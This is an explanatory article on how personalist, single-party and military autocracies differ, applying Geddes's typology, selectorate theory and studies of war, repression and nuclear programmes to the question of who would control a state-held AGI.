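# State control of AGI under one-man, single-party and military rule

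## Types of autocracy, and what it means for a state to hold AGI

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose rulers gained or keep power without fair, competitive elections. Political scientists often sort autocracies by who can constrain the ruler. In some, nobody reliably can. In others, a ruling party or the ruler's fellow military officers can, at least some of the time. Researchers have used these distinctions to explain how dictatorships fall, which ones start wars and how they treat their own citizens.

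Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work that people do, including the work of officials, analysts and military officers. Experts disagree about whether any existing system qualifies, and no autocracy is known to have one. Claims about how a dictator would use AGI are therefore inferences from theory or from how dictators have handled police forces, weapons programmes and narrower AI systems.

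An AGI is state-held when the people who run a state decide how to use it, whoever built it. A private company's system counts if the government can give the company orders it cannot in practice refuse. A system that a ministry rents from a foreign supplier counts only in part, because the supplier can cut off access. The supplier cannot do this to a government that has a copy of the system's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the system behaves) and runs them on its own machines.

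Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, including secret police who will make arrests and soldiers who will fire. These people can refuse, stall, leak or plot, and how easily they can do so varies a good deal between autocracies. An AGI could take over part of their work. That might free the ruler from depending on them, or it might only give whoever runs the AGI the power to obstruct him. The outcome may depend on the kind of regime.

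### Geddes's three types

The best-known classification comes from Barbara Geddes, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Panzano, in *Barbara Geddes, a Master of Comparative Politics*, reports that scholars of authoritarianism talk of a time before and after her work. Geddes wanted to explain why scholars of Latin America had found that transitions to democracy began with splits inside the regime, while scholars of Africa and Eastern Europe mostly saw the pressure come from outside it. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), she argued that both groups were right about their own cases, because dictatorships differ from each other as much as they differ from democracies, and different kinds were common in different regions. She tested the idea on 163 regimes in 94 countries.

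In a personalist regime, who gets office and its rewards is mostly up to one leader. He may be an officer and may have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can make decisions independently of him. In Argentina, for example, Juan Perón had a party behind him but kept a near monopoly over policy and appointments.

In a single-party regime, one party dominates access to office and control over policy, though other parties may exist legally and even compete. Many dictators create a party simply to support themselves, so the existence of a party is weak evidence that a regime is single-party. Geddes looks for an organisation that has some power over the leader at least part of the time, controls officials' careers, hands out benefits to supporters and turns out the vote. The Partido Revolucionario Institucional in Mexico qualifies, as do the Leninist parties of Eastern Europe. She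 classes a country as authoritarian if its ruling party has never lost the executive and usually wins more than two thirds of the legislature's seats, even where regional specialists consider it a democracy, as most do with Botswana. The category therefore runs from fairly mild governments to very harsh ones. Later authors often call these regimes dominant-party.

In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. The committee of senior officers that heads it is called a junta. In Brazil between 1964 and 1985, senior officers picked each president after consulting a few civilians. In El Salvador between 1948 and 1984, the army rigged elections so that its candidate always won. Some regimes fit more than one type, and Geddes gives them mixed labels such as military-personalist.

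Geddes argues that insiders want different things in each type of regime. According to the studies she draws together, most professional officers care more about the survival and unity of the army than about holding government office, and if politics threatens to split the army they can return to barracks with their careers intact. Party officials want to stay in office, and rival factions do better by sticking together than by bringing the party down. Members of a personalist leader's clique usually have no political base of their own and expect to fall with him. Geddes therefore expected military regimes to be the shortest-lived, and they were. These interests also affect obedience, although Geddes does not make this point. An officer who can return to his regiment has less to lose by refusing an order than a member of a leader's clique whose income, and perhaps life, depends on the man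 giving it.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) revises the scheme from Geddes's 1999 article. It classifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. This may be a ruling party, a royal family, the military as an institution, or a narrower group around one dictator. The classification covers informal rules as well as written ones, because many autocracies keep formally democratic institutions as a front for the people who really decide. The new categories include oligarchy, for states like South Africa before 1994, where elections were competitive but most people could not vote. They also include indirect military rule, where civilians win office but the army bans popular parties or dictates key policies.

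Geddes and colleagues focus on whose interests the leadership group represents and how far its members can limit the dictator. Selectorate theory, a rival approach, starts from the number of supporters a ruler needs. A junta and a strongman's clique can look identical by that measure, which is one reason Geddes and colleagues give for treating military and personalist regimes as separate types.

The revision's attention to the security apparatus is its most useful part for thinking about AGI. Governments could use an AGI for surveillance and policing. If it ended up in the same hands as the secret police, the 2014 coding of who controls the security apparatus would give a fair first guess at who would control the AGI.

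### Why a general can count as a personalist

The officers who overthrew Chile's elected government in 1973 intended to rule together. They chose General Augusto Pinochet to lead the junta because he was its most senior member and because, Geddes writes, they thought he was a safe choice: professional, respectful of rules, wooden and without charisma. He went on to make his power personal. Brazil's officers chose Humberto Castello Branco as their first president for much the same reasons, and he did resist doing so. Plotters who pick a man for his modesty may misjudge him, and if they do, they often have no way to enforce the bargain they struck before the coup.

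*Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014) describes how the bargain between a military leader and his fellow officers can break down. Just after a coup, nobody is sure how the new government will make decisions, and the leader needs the other officers' support because anyone who commands a few hundred troops might oust him. He therefore promises them a share of the spoils and a say in policy. He can make the promise believable by retiring from active duty, so that he no longer controls their careers, and by letting someone else run the security services. If the army is disciplined, the other members of the junta can promise in return that their subordinates will not rebel, and the arrangement tends to hold. They cannot credibly promise this if ethnic or personal rivalries divide the army, so the leader has good reason to organise civilian supporters, often in a party, as a counterweight.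 He then depends less on the officers and can play their factions off against each other. Personalisation is the general term for a leader's escape from the control of the party or army that brought him to power.

Pinochet stayed on active duty, which gave him control of army promotions and retirements for 16 years. Within the first few years, the army was highly loyal to him. Even so, Geddes put Chile in an intermediate category in 1999, along with Suharto's Indonesia, because the military kept some autonomy and influence in both. Her clear cases of officers who became personal dictators are Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Idi Amin in Uganda and Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic. Amin had many of his fellow officers murdered. Others held important posts under him but had little influence on basic decisions, so a government full of officers can still be one-man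 rule.

José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland, who built a competing data set, count a dictator as military if he wears a uniform or has ever worn one. They make an exception for service in the Second World War, and they treat men whose only fighting was in an insurgency as civilians. According to Geddes and colleagues, the uniform rule gives 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008 (a country-year is one country in one year), while their own rule gives 575, even with indirect military rule and military-personalist mixtures included. Egypt from 1952 to 2011, for example, is military by the uniform rule because every one of its leaders was a current or former officer, but Geddes and her co-authors class it as a mixture in which a dominant party has a large part.

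Anyone can check the uniform rule, and two people who apply it to the same ruler will nearly always agree. Its proponents also argue that officers bring the army's ready-made organisation into government, and that the rivals most likely to replace them are other officers. Geddes and colleagues accept that simple rules are better, other things being equal, but they want to study bargaining inside the dictator's inner circle, and knowing that a ruler is an officer is of little help with that. So they ask their coders a series of factual questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed, and combine the answers.

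If murdering fellow officers counts as a sign of personalism, then a later finding that personalist dictators are dangerous to their officers is partly a result of the coding. The co-authors themselves advise choosing data to suit the theory. The uniform rule suits a study of whether military training makes rulers more violent. The AGI comparison depends on whether anyone around the ruler can stop him, so the Geddes coding is clearly the better fit.

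### Personalism as a matter of degree

In 1999 Geddes gave each regime one type for its whole duration, which can hide a lot of change. If a regime had changed, she normally classified it by its later, more stable period. A junta that shared power in its early years and then lost it to one man would appear as one-man rule throughout.

"Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions" (2014) describes the border between types as a line drawn at one point on a continuum. Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings of 2011 sit close to that line. Their dictators had taken over much of the decision-making, but the ruling parties were entrenched in the bureaucracy and so kept some influence over decisions and how officials carried them out. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya falls on the personalist side. Axel Hadenius and Jan Teorell, who compiled a third data set, reject personalism as a type altogether, arguing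 that every dictatorship has some of it.

In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright uses historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate three underlying dimensions: party dominance, military rule and personalism. Each can change from year to year, so a regime can score high on party dominance while growing more personalist. Older typologies, which Wright compares with his results, lack this yearly information on personalism.

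A state's project to acquire AGI would take years, and the party or junta that approved it might have lost control of the leader by the time the system worked. China is the obvious case to watch, because observers disagree about how far Xi Jinping has freed himself from the Communist Party. A score can show that a leader has become less constrained, but it does not identify the people who could still say no to him.

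### Monarchies, and which autocracies could hold an AGI

In a monarchy a royal family controls policy, the succession and the security forces. The king's relatives often fill the main ministries and help choose his successor, so the family can constrain him, much as a party or an officer corps can constrain other rulers. Geddes left monarchies out of her 1999 data. The 2014 data include 12 that collapsed between 1946 and 2010 and seven that were still in power at the end of that period. The 2014 paper draws few conclusions from so small a group, and the comparison between personalist, single-party and military rule leaves monarchies out for the same reason.

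Leaving monarchies out of the three types matters more because those in the Gulf are rich. Training a frontier system takes very large numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and a research staff that few countries have. Among autocracies, only China, a single-party state, has companies that train general-purpose models anywhere near the level of the leading American ones, and American export controls restrict the chips they can buy. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money and energy for large data centres, but they depend on foreign chips and need the US government's permission to import them. Russia has capable engineers and some models of its own, but it lacks the computing power to compete at the frontier. No state under military rule is close to being able to compete there.

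If an AGI were built under an autocracy in the next few years, it would most likely be Chinese. But a personalist ruler or a junta could end up with an AGI that neither could have built, by downloading published weights, or by buying or stealing them. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them, which takes far less computing power than training them. Nobody knows whether a developer would publish or sell the weights of a true AGI. A regime with few chips could also run only a few copies, perhaps enough to advise its leaders but too few to replace a ministry.

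### Four questions

To compare regimes this different, it helps to put the same questions to each of them about whatever instrument they held, whether that was a police force, a weapons programme or an AI system:

- Who can order its use?
- Who must carry the order out?
- Who can refuse?
- Who can remove the person who gives the order?

Geddes and colleagues give an example from Chile just after the coup, drawing on a study by the political scientist Pablo Policzer. The army officers who ran the regions were responsible for dealing with the regime's domestic "enemies". In some regions, extremist commanders killed many civilians they believed were leftists, sometimes after a perfunctory military trial. In others, commanders followed the existing law and treated prisoners humanely, and a few had the courage to resist the Arellano mission, Pinochet's attempt to impose a hard line on them.

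Pinochet and the junta could order repression, but regional commanders had to carry it out, and some refused. The junta responded by moving internal repression from the regular army, which was dividing over the matter, to a specialised and centralised security service. In principle the other members of the junta could have removed Pinochet, but his control of army promotions made that harder every year.

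An AGI that followed orders could let a ruler rely on far fewer people to carry them out. Someone would still have to run the data centre and control access to the system.

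## Selectorate theory: how many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory tries to explain rulers' behavior by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in who leads. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory. Their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) uses it to explain why some leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption and war keep it.

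In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, depends on the voting rules. In an autocracy, the selectorate is the people whose position, such as a military rank or party membership, lets them hope to install or remove leaders. The ruler often needs the support of only a handful of powerful men. He needs some of them for the work they do, such as running the secret police. An AGI that did this work would let him rule with a smaller W, and the theory offers a way to estimate what he would gain.

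### Private rewards and loyalty

Leaders in the theory buy support with a mixture of public and private goods. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone, while private goods, such as monopolies, bribes and access to shops that sell scarce imports, go only to the people the leader picks. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with 1,000 dollars, who can spend it all on a public good worth 20 dollars to each person in the country or share it out among her coalition. If she needs ten supporters, each can have 100 dollars and will prefer the cash, but if she needs a hundred, each can have only ten dollars and will prefer the public good. A larger coalition (W) should therefore push leaders towards policies that help everybody.

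The size of S affects loyalty. Suppose a challenger asks one of the leader's supporters to defect. The challenger can't credibly promise him a lasting place, because once in office the challenger will rebuild his coalition from the people he gets on with best, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. In the model, the defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. If the new ruler needs 20 people and has 2,000 to choose from, the chance is one in a hundred. The sitting leader already knows who her natural supporters are, so she can promise them a steady income and keep them with less money than the challenger offers.

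Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a leader would most like a tiny winning coalition (W) and a huge selectorate (S), as in an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Almost anyone could in principle join the coalition, so its members know that the leader can easily replace them.

### The price of a supporter

The full model is a repeated game with both public and private goods. The version below leaves out public goods and assumes that supporters value money in proportion to its amount. It is an illustration, and its regime sizes are invented.

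In each period the ruler has revenue R and pays each supporter g. Supporters discount future income by a factor d, so if d = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. The income of a supporter who stays loyal permanently is therefore worth g/(1 − d).

A defector gets one large payment. The challenger can offer to spend the entire revenue on the W people who bring him to power, so the defector's share is R/W. From the next period on, he has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where he would again earn g. He stays loyal if

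$$\frac{g}{1-d} \;\ge\; \frac{R}{W} + \frac{W}{S}\cdot\frac{d\,g}{1-d}$$

Solving for g gives the least the ruler can pay him:

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{R}{W}\cdot\frac{1-d}{1-dW/S}$$

The ruler pays W supporters, so in total he spends a share (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S) of revenue and keeps the rest. The share he spends depends only on how patient the supporters are and on the ratio W/S.

The table gives the result for three imaginary regimes with d = 0.9. The middle column of percentages shows the result if an AGI replaces half of each coalition and S stays the same. The last column is based on one more assumption, which the next part explains.

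| Regime | W | S | Share of revenue the ruler must spend | With AGI replacing half of W | With an AGI that only the ruler in office can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 6 | 10 | 21.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
| Single party | 200 | 2,000 | 11.0% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| One man | 20 | 2,000 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The junta leader gains most from halving his coalition. His fellow officers start with a six-in-ten chance of a place in the next government, so they lose little by defecting and he has to pay them well. When W falls to three, their chance falls to three in ten, and they become cheaper to keep. Under one man the chance is only one in a hundred, and cutting it to one in two hundred barely lowers the ruler's bill, which is already close to its lower limit of 1 − d, or 10%. The limit is above zero because even a supporter with no hope of a place under the next ruler would be tempted by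 the challenger's one-off payment, so the ruler has to compensate him for turning it down.

Each remaining supporter earns more after the cut. An officer's share of revenue in the junta rises from 3.6% to 4.6%, and a member's share in the strongman's clique rises from 0.5% to 1.0%, because the challenger can divide the whole revenue among fewer people. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find in the full model that members of a small coalition gain if it shrinks further, so long as they stay in it. Officers who felt sure of their own seats might therefore welcome an AGI that replaced some of their colleagues.

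The drop from 21.7% to 13.7% is overstated. The formula holds in the full model only when W is no more than (S + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for ten officers, and the junta's W is six. If a challenger needs six of the ten officers, the leader can block him by keeping only five. The full model's rule for this case, simplified in the same way, gives 15.2% instead of 21.7%, so the AGI saves the junta leader only about one and a half percentage points.

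The result also depends on what happens to the officers whom the AGI replaces. In the table, they keep their rank and could serve under another leader. If they left the army instead, S would fall to seven and the junta's bill would be 16.3%. If the AGI reduced S in the same proportion as W, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the bill in all three regimes.

### Whether a challenger can use the AGI too

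The halved coalitions in the table rest on the assumption that a challenger could also use the AGI. He too would need only half as many people, so he could offer each of them twice as much.

If the AGI instead obeys only the person in office, plotters have to recruit the full number of people without its help, although the winner takes control of it afterwards. The one-off payment to each defector returns to its original size, but the ruler has to match it for only half as many supporters. This halves his bill compared with the case where both sides have the AGI, to 6.8% in the junta, 5.2% in the party and 5.0% under one man. A strongman saves almost nothing from a shared AGI but halves his costs with an exclusive one, so in this model his main interest is in making sure that nobody else can give it orders.

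AGI could also help a challenger in a way the table ignores. The ruler gets loyalty cheaply only because defectors don't know whether the challenger will keep them. If a challenger could work out in advance which officials he would want, and convince them of it, their chance of a place would rise from W/S to 1. Under the formula, the ruler would then have to hand over all the revenue. Nobody knows whether an AGI could help plotters make such promises believable, but the example shows how much of a dictator's advantage depends on plotters being unable to trust each other.

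Supporters may also fear that the AGI will replace them. A ruler has an advantage over a challenger because he can promise his supporters a steady income, but an official who expects to lose his job to a machine has reason to doubt that promise. Suppose that in each period there is a one-in-five chance that the AGI will replace him, whoever is in power. He then cares less about future income he may not receive, and his discount factor in effect falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The bill under one-man rule rises from 10.1% to 28.2%. In the full model too, leaders have to spend more on impatient supporters. A ruler known to be building a replacement for his officials could therefore have to pay them more until it worked, and they could perhaps be more dangerous to him during that time.

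### Revenue that needs no workers

The sums treat revenue as fixed, but rulers get most of theirs by taxing people who work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues extend the model so that the leader sets a tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. A leader with a small coalition chooses the rate that raises the most revenue and compensates her supporters for the tax they pay. At a higher rate, people would work so much less that revenue would fall.

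People outside the selectorate cannot vote or plot, but they can work less. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that this is their only hold over the ruler in the 2003 version of the theory. An AGI that did most of the work would take it away. In the simplified calculation, doubling the revenue leaves every percentage the same, so a strongman would still keep about 90% of a total twice as large. The challenger's best offer would also double, and a successful plotter would have more to seize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a leader's unspent money also helps her in a crisis, because she can use it to pay supporters extra.

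*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, adds revolt by ordinary people to the model. A leader who fears a revolution can placate people with more public goods, or she can restrict the public goods that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and information. Her choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. If it came from data centres rather than taxes on people's work, she would lose less by stopping them from meeting and talking. This is an inference from the model, and no government has yet been in that position.

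Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He argues that owners of capital and workers have always needed each other, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this. A country's output and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Its elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. He also thinks the economy might shrink in this scenario, because people who expect to lose to machines may stop learning new skills. If so, a ruler could end up with a larger share of a smaller economy.

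Few people have applied selectorate theory itself to AI, mostly in online essays. They usually argue that AI will reduce the number of people a ruler needs, and that governments will then favour ever smaller groups at everyone else's expense. The model partly supports this, since a smaller winning coalition shifts spending from public to private goods. But regimes with very small coalitions already spend little on public goods, so the change should be largest in democracies and in autocracies with larger coalitions.

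### How good the evidence is

*The Logic of Political Survival* contains many statistical tests, and most seemed to support the theory. For example, countries with a larger W had less illiteracy, longer life expectancy and faster economic growth. Such countries are also more democratic, so the tests had to show that W mattered independently of democracy.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in how the tests controlled for democracy. The usual method is to include both W and a country's democracy score in the regression. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead worked out how much of the democracy score W and S could predict, and included only the remainder. The remainder has no correlation with W, so any effect that W and democracy shared counted as an effect of W, as if democracy had been left out.

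Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the actual democracy scores. Of the 70 results they checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five were significant in the opposite direction. The theory predicts that government spending rises with W, and the original estimate was positive, at 2.32. The corrected estimate was −4.47, so larger coalitions went with lower spending. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add 13.5 years to life expectancy was also more than four times too high.

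Clarke and Stone also mention that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the 2003 data, which measure W on a five-point scale and S on a three-point scale. This problem matters more than the previous one for comparing dictatorships, because the difference between the junta and the strongman in the table comes entirely from W/S, and the 2003 data cannot separate its effect from that of W. When Clarke and Stone tried another measure of W/S, ten results contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and two supported it. They accept that the theory may still be correct and that the data may be at fault.

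In a 2008 reply, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow, Siverson and Smith accepted the criticism of their method but rejected the conclusion that W fails to predict public and private goods. They offered new tests that control for other elements of democracy. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the reply did not solve the problem of measuring W and S.

Fourteen years later, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, tried to fix the measurement of W using data from the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates countries' political institutions in detail. Their new indicator generally accounted for 30 measures of government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type did, including among non-democracies alone.

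This is better evidence than the 2003 tests because it compared W directly with its rivals, using only autocracies. But two of the theory's inventors ran the comparison, and it covered only what governments provide. It did not test whether a small W/S makes insiders loyal, which the calculations about AGI assume.

### Size against constraint

Even with perfect data, W and S might be the wrong things to count. In their later review, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson conclude that the theory is "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule", partly because the selectorate means little in countries where no working institution decides who takes over. The junta in the table has an S of ten because only the senior officers are counted. If any of a thousand officers could plausibly join the next government, S is 1,000 and the junta's bill falls from 21.7% to 10.1%,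 the same as under one man. Most of the contrast between the two regimes therefore depends on who is counted. The strongman's figure is less sensitive to this choice, because W/S is close to zero on any reasonable count.

Gallagher and Hanson also object to the assumption that all members of the selectorate want the same things. In their 2013 chapter they write that the model "assumes away politics itself". The theory predicts that communist countries should look like North Korea, but they point to China and Vietnam, where a narrow elite has presided over fast growth and large falls in poverty. They think the composition of a ruling coalition matters at least as much as its size, since a small group may want growth or other things that happen to produce it.

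They also criticise the later version of the theory, which allows for revolts, for treating roads, schools, free speech and free assembly as a single quantity of public goods. In that model a ruler cannot provide more roads and schools while restricting speech and assembly, as China's government has done. An AGI could plausibly make this combination easier by raising output and watching for dissent, so a model that rules it out is a poor guide to a state that controls AGI.

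Geddes and colleagues agree that the group whose support a dictator needs is central to understanding autocracies. But they object that W and S can have the same relative sizes under a junta and under a strongman's clique, even though the junta's officers are better able to restrain their leader. Counting supporters also misses changes in who belongs to the group. When officers from one ethnic group overthrow a military government dominated by another, Geddes and colleagues count the result as a new regime, although the ruling group's size and structure may be the same.

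Part of this objection could be built into the model. In the simplified version, a defector whom the new ruler drops gets nothing from then on. That is roughly true of a strongman's cronies, but officers often have a career to return to. Suppose that in the table's one-man regime, with a W of 20 and an S of 2,000, supporters who lose their place keep half their former income. The ruler's bill rises from 10.1% to 18.3%. Two regimes with the same W and S can therefore need very different amounts of money to keep their supporters loyal, depending on what those supporters would still have if they lost their place.

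Geddes and Magaloni disagree about why party and military regimes differ. Geddes assumes that officers and party officials have different goals. Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, assumes that every dictator wants to stay in office and make as much money from it as possible, and attributes the difference to how credibly he can share power with his supporters. Her approach is closer to selectorate theory, which also gives all leaders the same motive. But it emphasizes the ruler's promises, and counting his supporters reveals little about whether they can make him keep those promises.

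Insiders also have to be able to act together. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain*, a study of elite influence in non-democracies, includes a measure of elites' potential to coordinate. In earlier measures, a single party, for example, had the same effect in every country, whether or not there was also a legislature or a dominant army. The newer measure allows the effect to vary. If the three officers who remained in the junta after the AGI arrived trusted each other, they might restrain their leader better than six who did not, but the formula would reflect only their smaller number.

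Selectorate theory also leaves out the decision whether to carry out an order. The supporters in its model choose only between the leader and a challenger. Some of the Chilean commanders who resisted Pinochet's hard line in 1973 treated their prisoners humanely without trying to remove him from office. An AGI that did the work of guards and censors might leave the size of the winning coalition (W) the same, because the ruler never needed the guards' support to stay in power, but it would still replace people who could have refused his orders.

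## Survival, war, nuclear weapons and repression by regime type

Selectorate theory predicts that junta leaders will be especially insecure dictators, because their fellow officers lose little by changing sides. Data on how often dictators fall support this. Political scientists have also compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start wars, seek nuclear weapons and use violence against their own citizens. Much of this work relies on Barbara Geddes's regime types or on measures built from her data, so a mistake in her coding would affect much of it.

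### How long leaders and regimes last

Geddes and colleagues combined their list of 280 regimes with two databases of leaders' dates in office. For each regime type, they calculated the yearly chance that a leader would lose office and that the regime would end, leaving out leaders who died naturally or fell to a foreign invasion. Military regimes had the least secure leaders, with between 16% and 20% losing office each year, depending on the database. The regimes themselves ended less often, at about 13% a year, because officers sometimes replace their leader and carry on governing. About 5% of monarchs lost office each year, and about 2% of monarchies ended.

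Leaders of dominant-party regimes lost office slightly more often than monarchs, but many of their regimes continued under someone else. Personalist leaders and their regimes lost power at similar rates, because few of these regimes outlasted their leader. Haiti under the Duvaliers, where a son succeeded his father, is an exception. Military and personalist regimes together had a median life of eight years. In one common data set, a country's whole unbroken period of dictatorship has a median length of 23 years, and dominant-party regimes and monarchies lasted about that long.

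The figures for leaders are slightly too low because, as *New Data Set*, the prepublication version of Geddes, Wright and Frantz's 2014 article, explains, they include only leaders in power on 1 January. A general who seized power in March and lost it that October does not appear. Geddes, Wright and Frantz also put mixed military-personalist regimes in the military group, which blurs the comparison between juntas and one-man rule.

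If a junta leader's risk of losing office stays at 16% to 20% a year, he has a 33% to 42% chance of still being in power at the end of a five-year AGI programme, and his regime has about a 50% chance of surviving that long. A king has a 77% chance of still being in power, and his monarchy has about a 90% chance of surviving. The junta leader would therefore probably be building the system for a successor, who might well be another autocrat, because more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to a new dictatorship.

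### What happens to leaders afterwards

Geddes and colleagues also found that 69% of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed immediately after losing office, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. Monarchs and military leaders fell in between. A ruling party or a professional army often survives a change of regime, and it can protect its old leader or hold the new government to a promise of immunity. Personalist leaders usually have no such organisation.

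The first two columns of figures below give the share of leaders who escaped all three fates when their regime fell. The last column gives the share of regime collapses that involved coercion, such as a coup, an uprising or an invasion.

| Regime type | Leader unharmed, new dictatorship follows | Leader unharmed, democracy follows | Regimes that ended through coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 16% | 36% | More than 80% |
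| Military | 37% | 63% | Less than half |
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% | More than 60% |

A rough calculation shows how these odds could affect a leader's choices. Suppose he faces mass protests and can either negotiate a transition to democracy or order a crackdown. If the crackdown fails, a new dictatorship replaces him. Say that staying in office is worth 1 to him, a safe retirement 0.5 (an invented figure), and exile, prison or death nothing. A negotiated exit is then worth 0.18 to a personalist leader, half of his 36% chance of a safe one, and a failed crackdown is worth 0.08. If q is the chance that the crackdown works, he does better by ordering it when

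$$q + 0.08\,(1-q) > 0.18$$

which means when q is above about 11%. The same sum gives 16% for a military leader and 27% for a party leader. If an AGI raised the chance of success from 5% to 20%, the personalist and military leaders would switch from negotiating to fighting, while the party leader would still negotiate.

But a military leader's own odds don't reliably predict what his regime will do. The calculation implies that he should fight sooner than a party leader, yet military regimes are the only type in the table that usually end without coercion. Officers who can go back to barracks have little reason to fight for their leader, and he can't carry out a crackdown without them. If an AGI could do their work, he would no longer need them, and his personal fear of prison would have much more influence on what the regime did.

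Leaders' fates may partly reflect what they did in office, since rulers who kill more people make more enemies. Personalist leaders could therefore end up in prison because they were violent, even if fear of prison didn't cause the violence. Either way, a ruler who has already ordered killings has reason to fear prison. Geddes and colleagues conclude that a foreign government might push an army or a ruling party towards democracy by cutting aid, but would probably have to offer a personalist leader safe exile as well.

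### War

Leaders who fear punishment may also be more willing to attack a neighbour, since a war can rally support at home. The political scientist Jessica Weeks puts more weight on the people around the leader. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she classifies dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether the regime is civilian or military.

| Weeks's type | Civilian or military | Can insiders punish the leader? | Example |
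|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian | Yes | Communist North Vietnam |
| Junta | Military | Yes | Argentina, 1976–1983 |
| Boss | Civilian | No | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| Strongman | Military | No | Uganda under Idi Amin |

Weeks expects party officials in a machine to be sceptical of using force and to hold the leader responsible if a war goes badly. Officers in a junta can also punish their leader, but their training makes them more likely to think force works. Nobody can reliably restrain a boss or a strongman, and the men who win such positions tend to be comfortable with violence. She tested this on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Machines were no more belligerent than democracies, and the other three types started more disputes.

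*Dictators at War and Peace* (Weeks, 2014) adds historical cases, including Stalin's Soviet Union and Japan's military government before and during the Second World War. It also finds that some kinds of regime are more likely to win the wars they start, and that personalist leaders can survive all but the most serious defeats. Weeks's results on parties and one-man rule agree with earlier work. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) starts from the finding that single-party regimes are somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and personalist ones more prone to conflict, and extends it by examining who starts disputes in every pairing of regime types.

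In *Institutions of the offensive* (2006), which covers disputes between 1950 and 1992, Brian Lai and Dan Slater argue that researchers have paid too much attention to whether one man makes the decisions. They think a regime's aggression depends more on whether it rests on a party or on the army. A party helps to keep the elite together and the public quiet. Military rulers lack that help, so they are more likely to look for support by picking fights abroad, whether or not one man dominates.

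The two explanations lead to opposite expectations about AGI. If Lai and Slater are right, a military regime that used an AGI to control its population would have less need for foreign disputes. If Weeks is right, the effect depends on regime insiders. An AGI that made party officials easier to replace would weaken the people who keep single-party regimes out of wars, and one that let a state fight with fewer soldiers might make even those officials less cautious.

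Neither explanation fully accounts for geography. A country with a dangerous neighbour tends to have a large army, which is well placed to seize power, and whoever governs that country has more reason to fight. Military rule and frequent disputes could therefore go together even if officers were no more warlike than anyone else.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest of these subjects to AGI, because a government has to decide to build them, pay for them over many years and hide or defend the decision abroad. Earlier studies mostly found that a country's political system made little difference to whether it tried to build them. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argue that those studies missed the effect because they grouped all dictatorships together when comparing them with democracies. They argue that personalist leaders have more reason to want nuclear weapons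 and fewer people to stop them.

A one-man ruler seeks nuclear weapons to protect himself as well as his country. A nuclear weapon may deter a foreign power from overthrowing him, even if his conventional army is weak. Building a strong army is dangerous for him because it means arming and training the people best placed to remove him. No one inside his regime can halt a nuclear programme, even if it is expensive and brings international condemnation.

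In a 2012 draft of the article, Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions about each regime, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. They counted the years from 1946 to 2009 in which each country was pursuing nuclear weapons but did not yet have them. Researchers disagree about when some programmes began, so they did the analysis with two sets of dates. With one set, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7% of their years, compared with 2.1% for all other governments, including democracies. With the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%.

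Personalist regimes get into more conflicts, and conflicts make a country want nuclear weapons. If one-man rule causes some of those conflicts, controlling for conflict would remove part of the effect that Way and Weeks wanted to measure. Their main models therefore use the number of land borders as a stand-in for danger, because a dictator rarely changes his country's geography. In models that also control for military resources and wealth and exclude the smallest economies, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five times higher under personalist rule using one set of dates and six times higher using the other.

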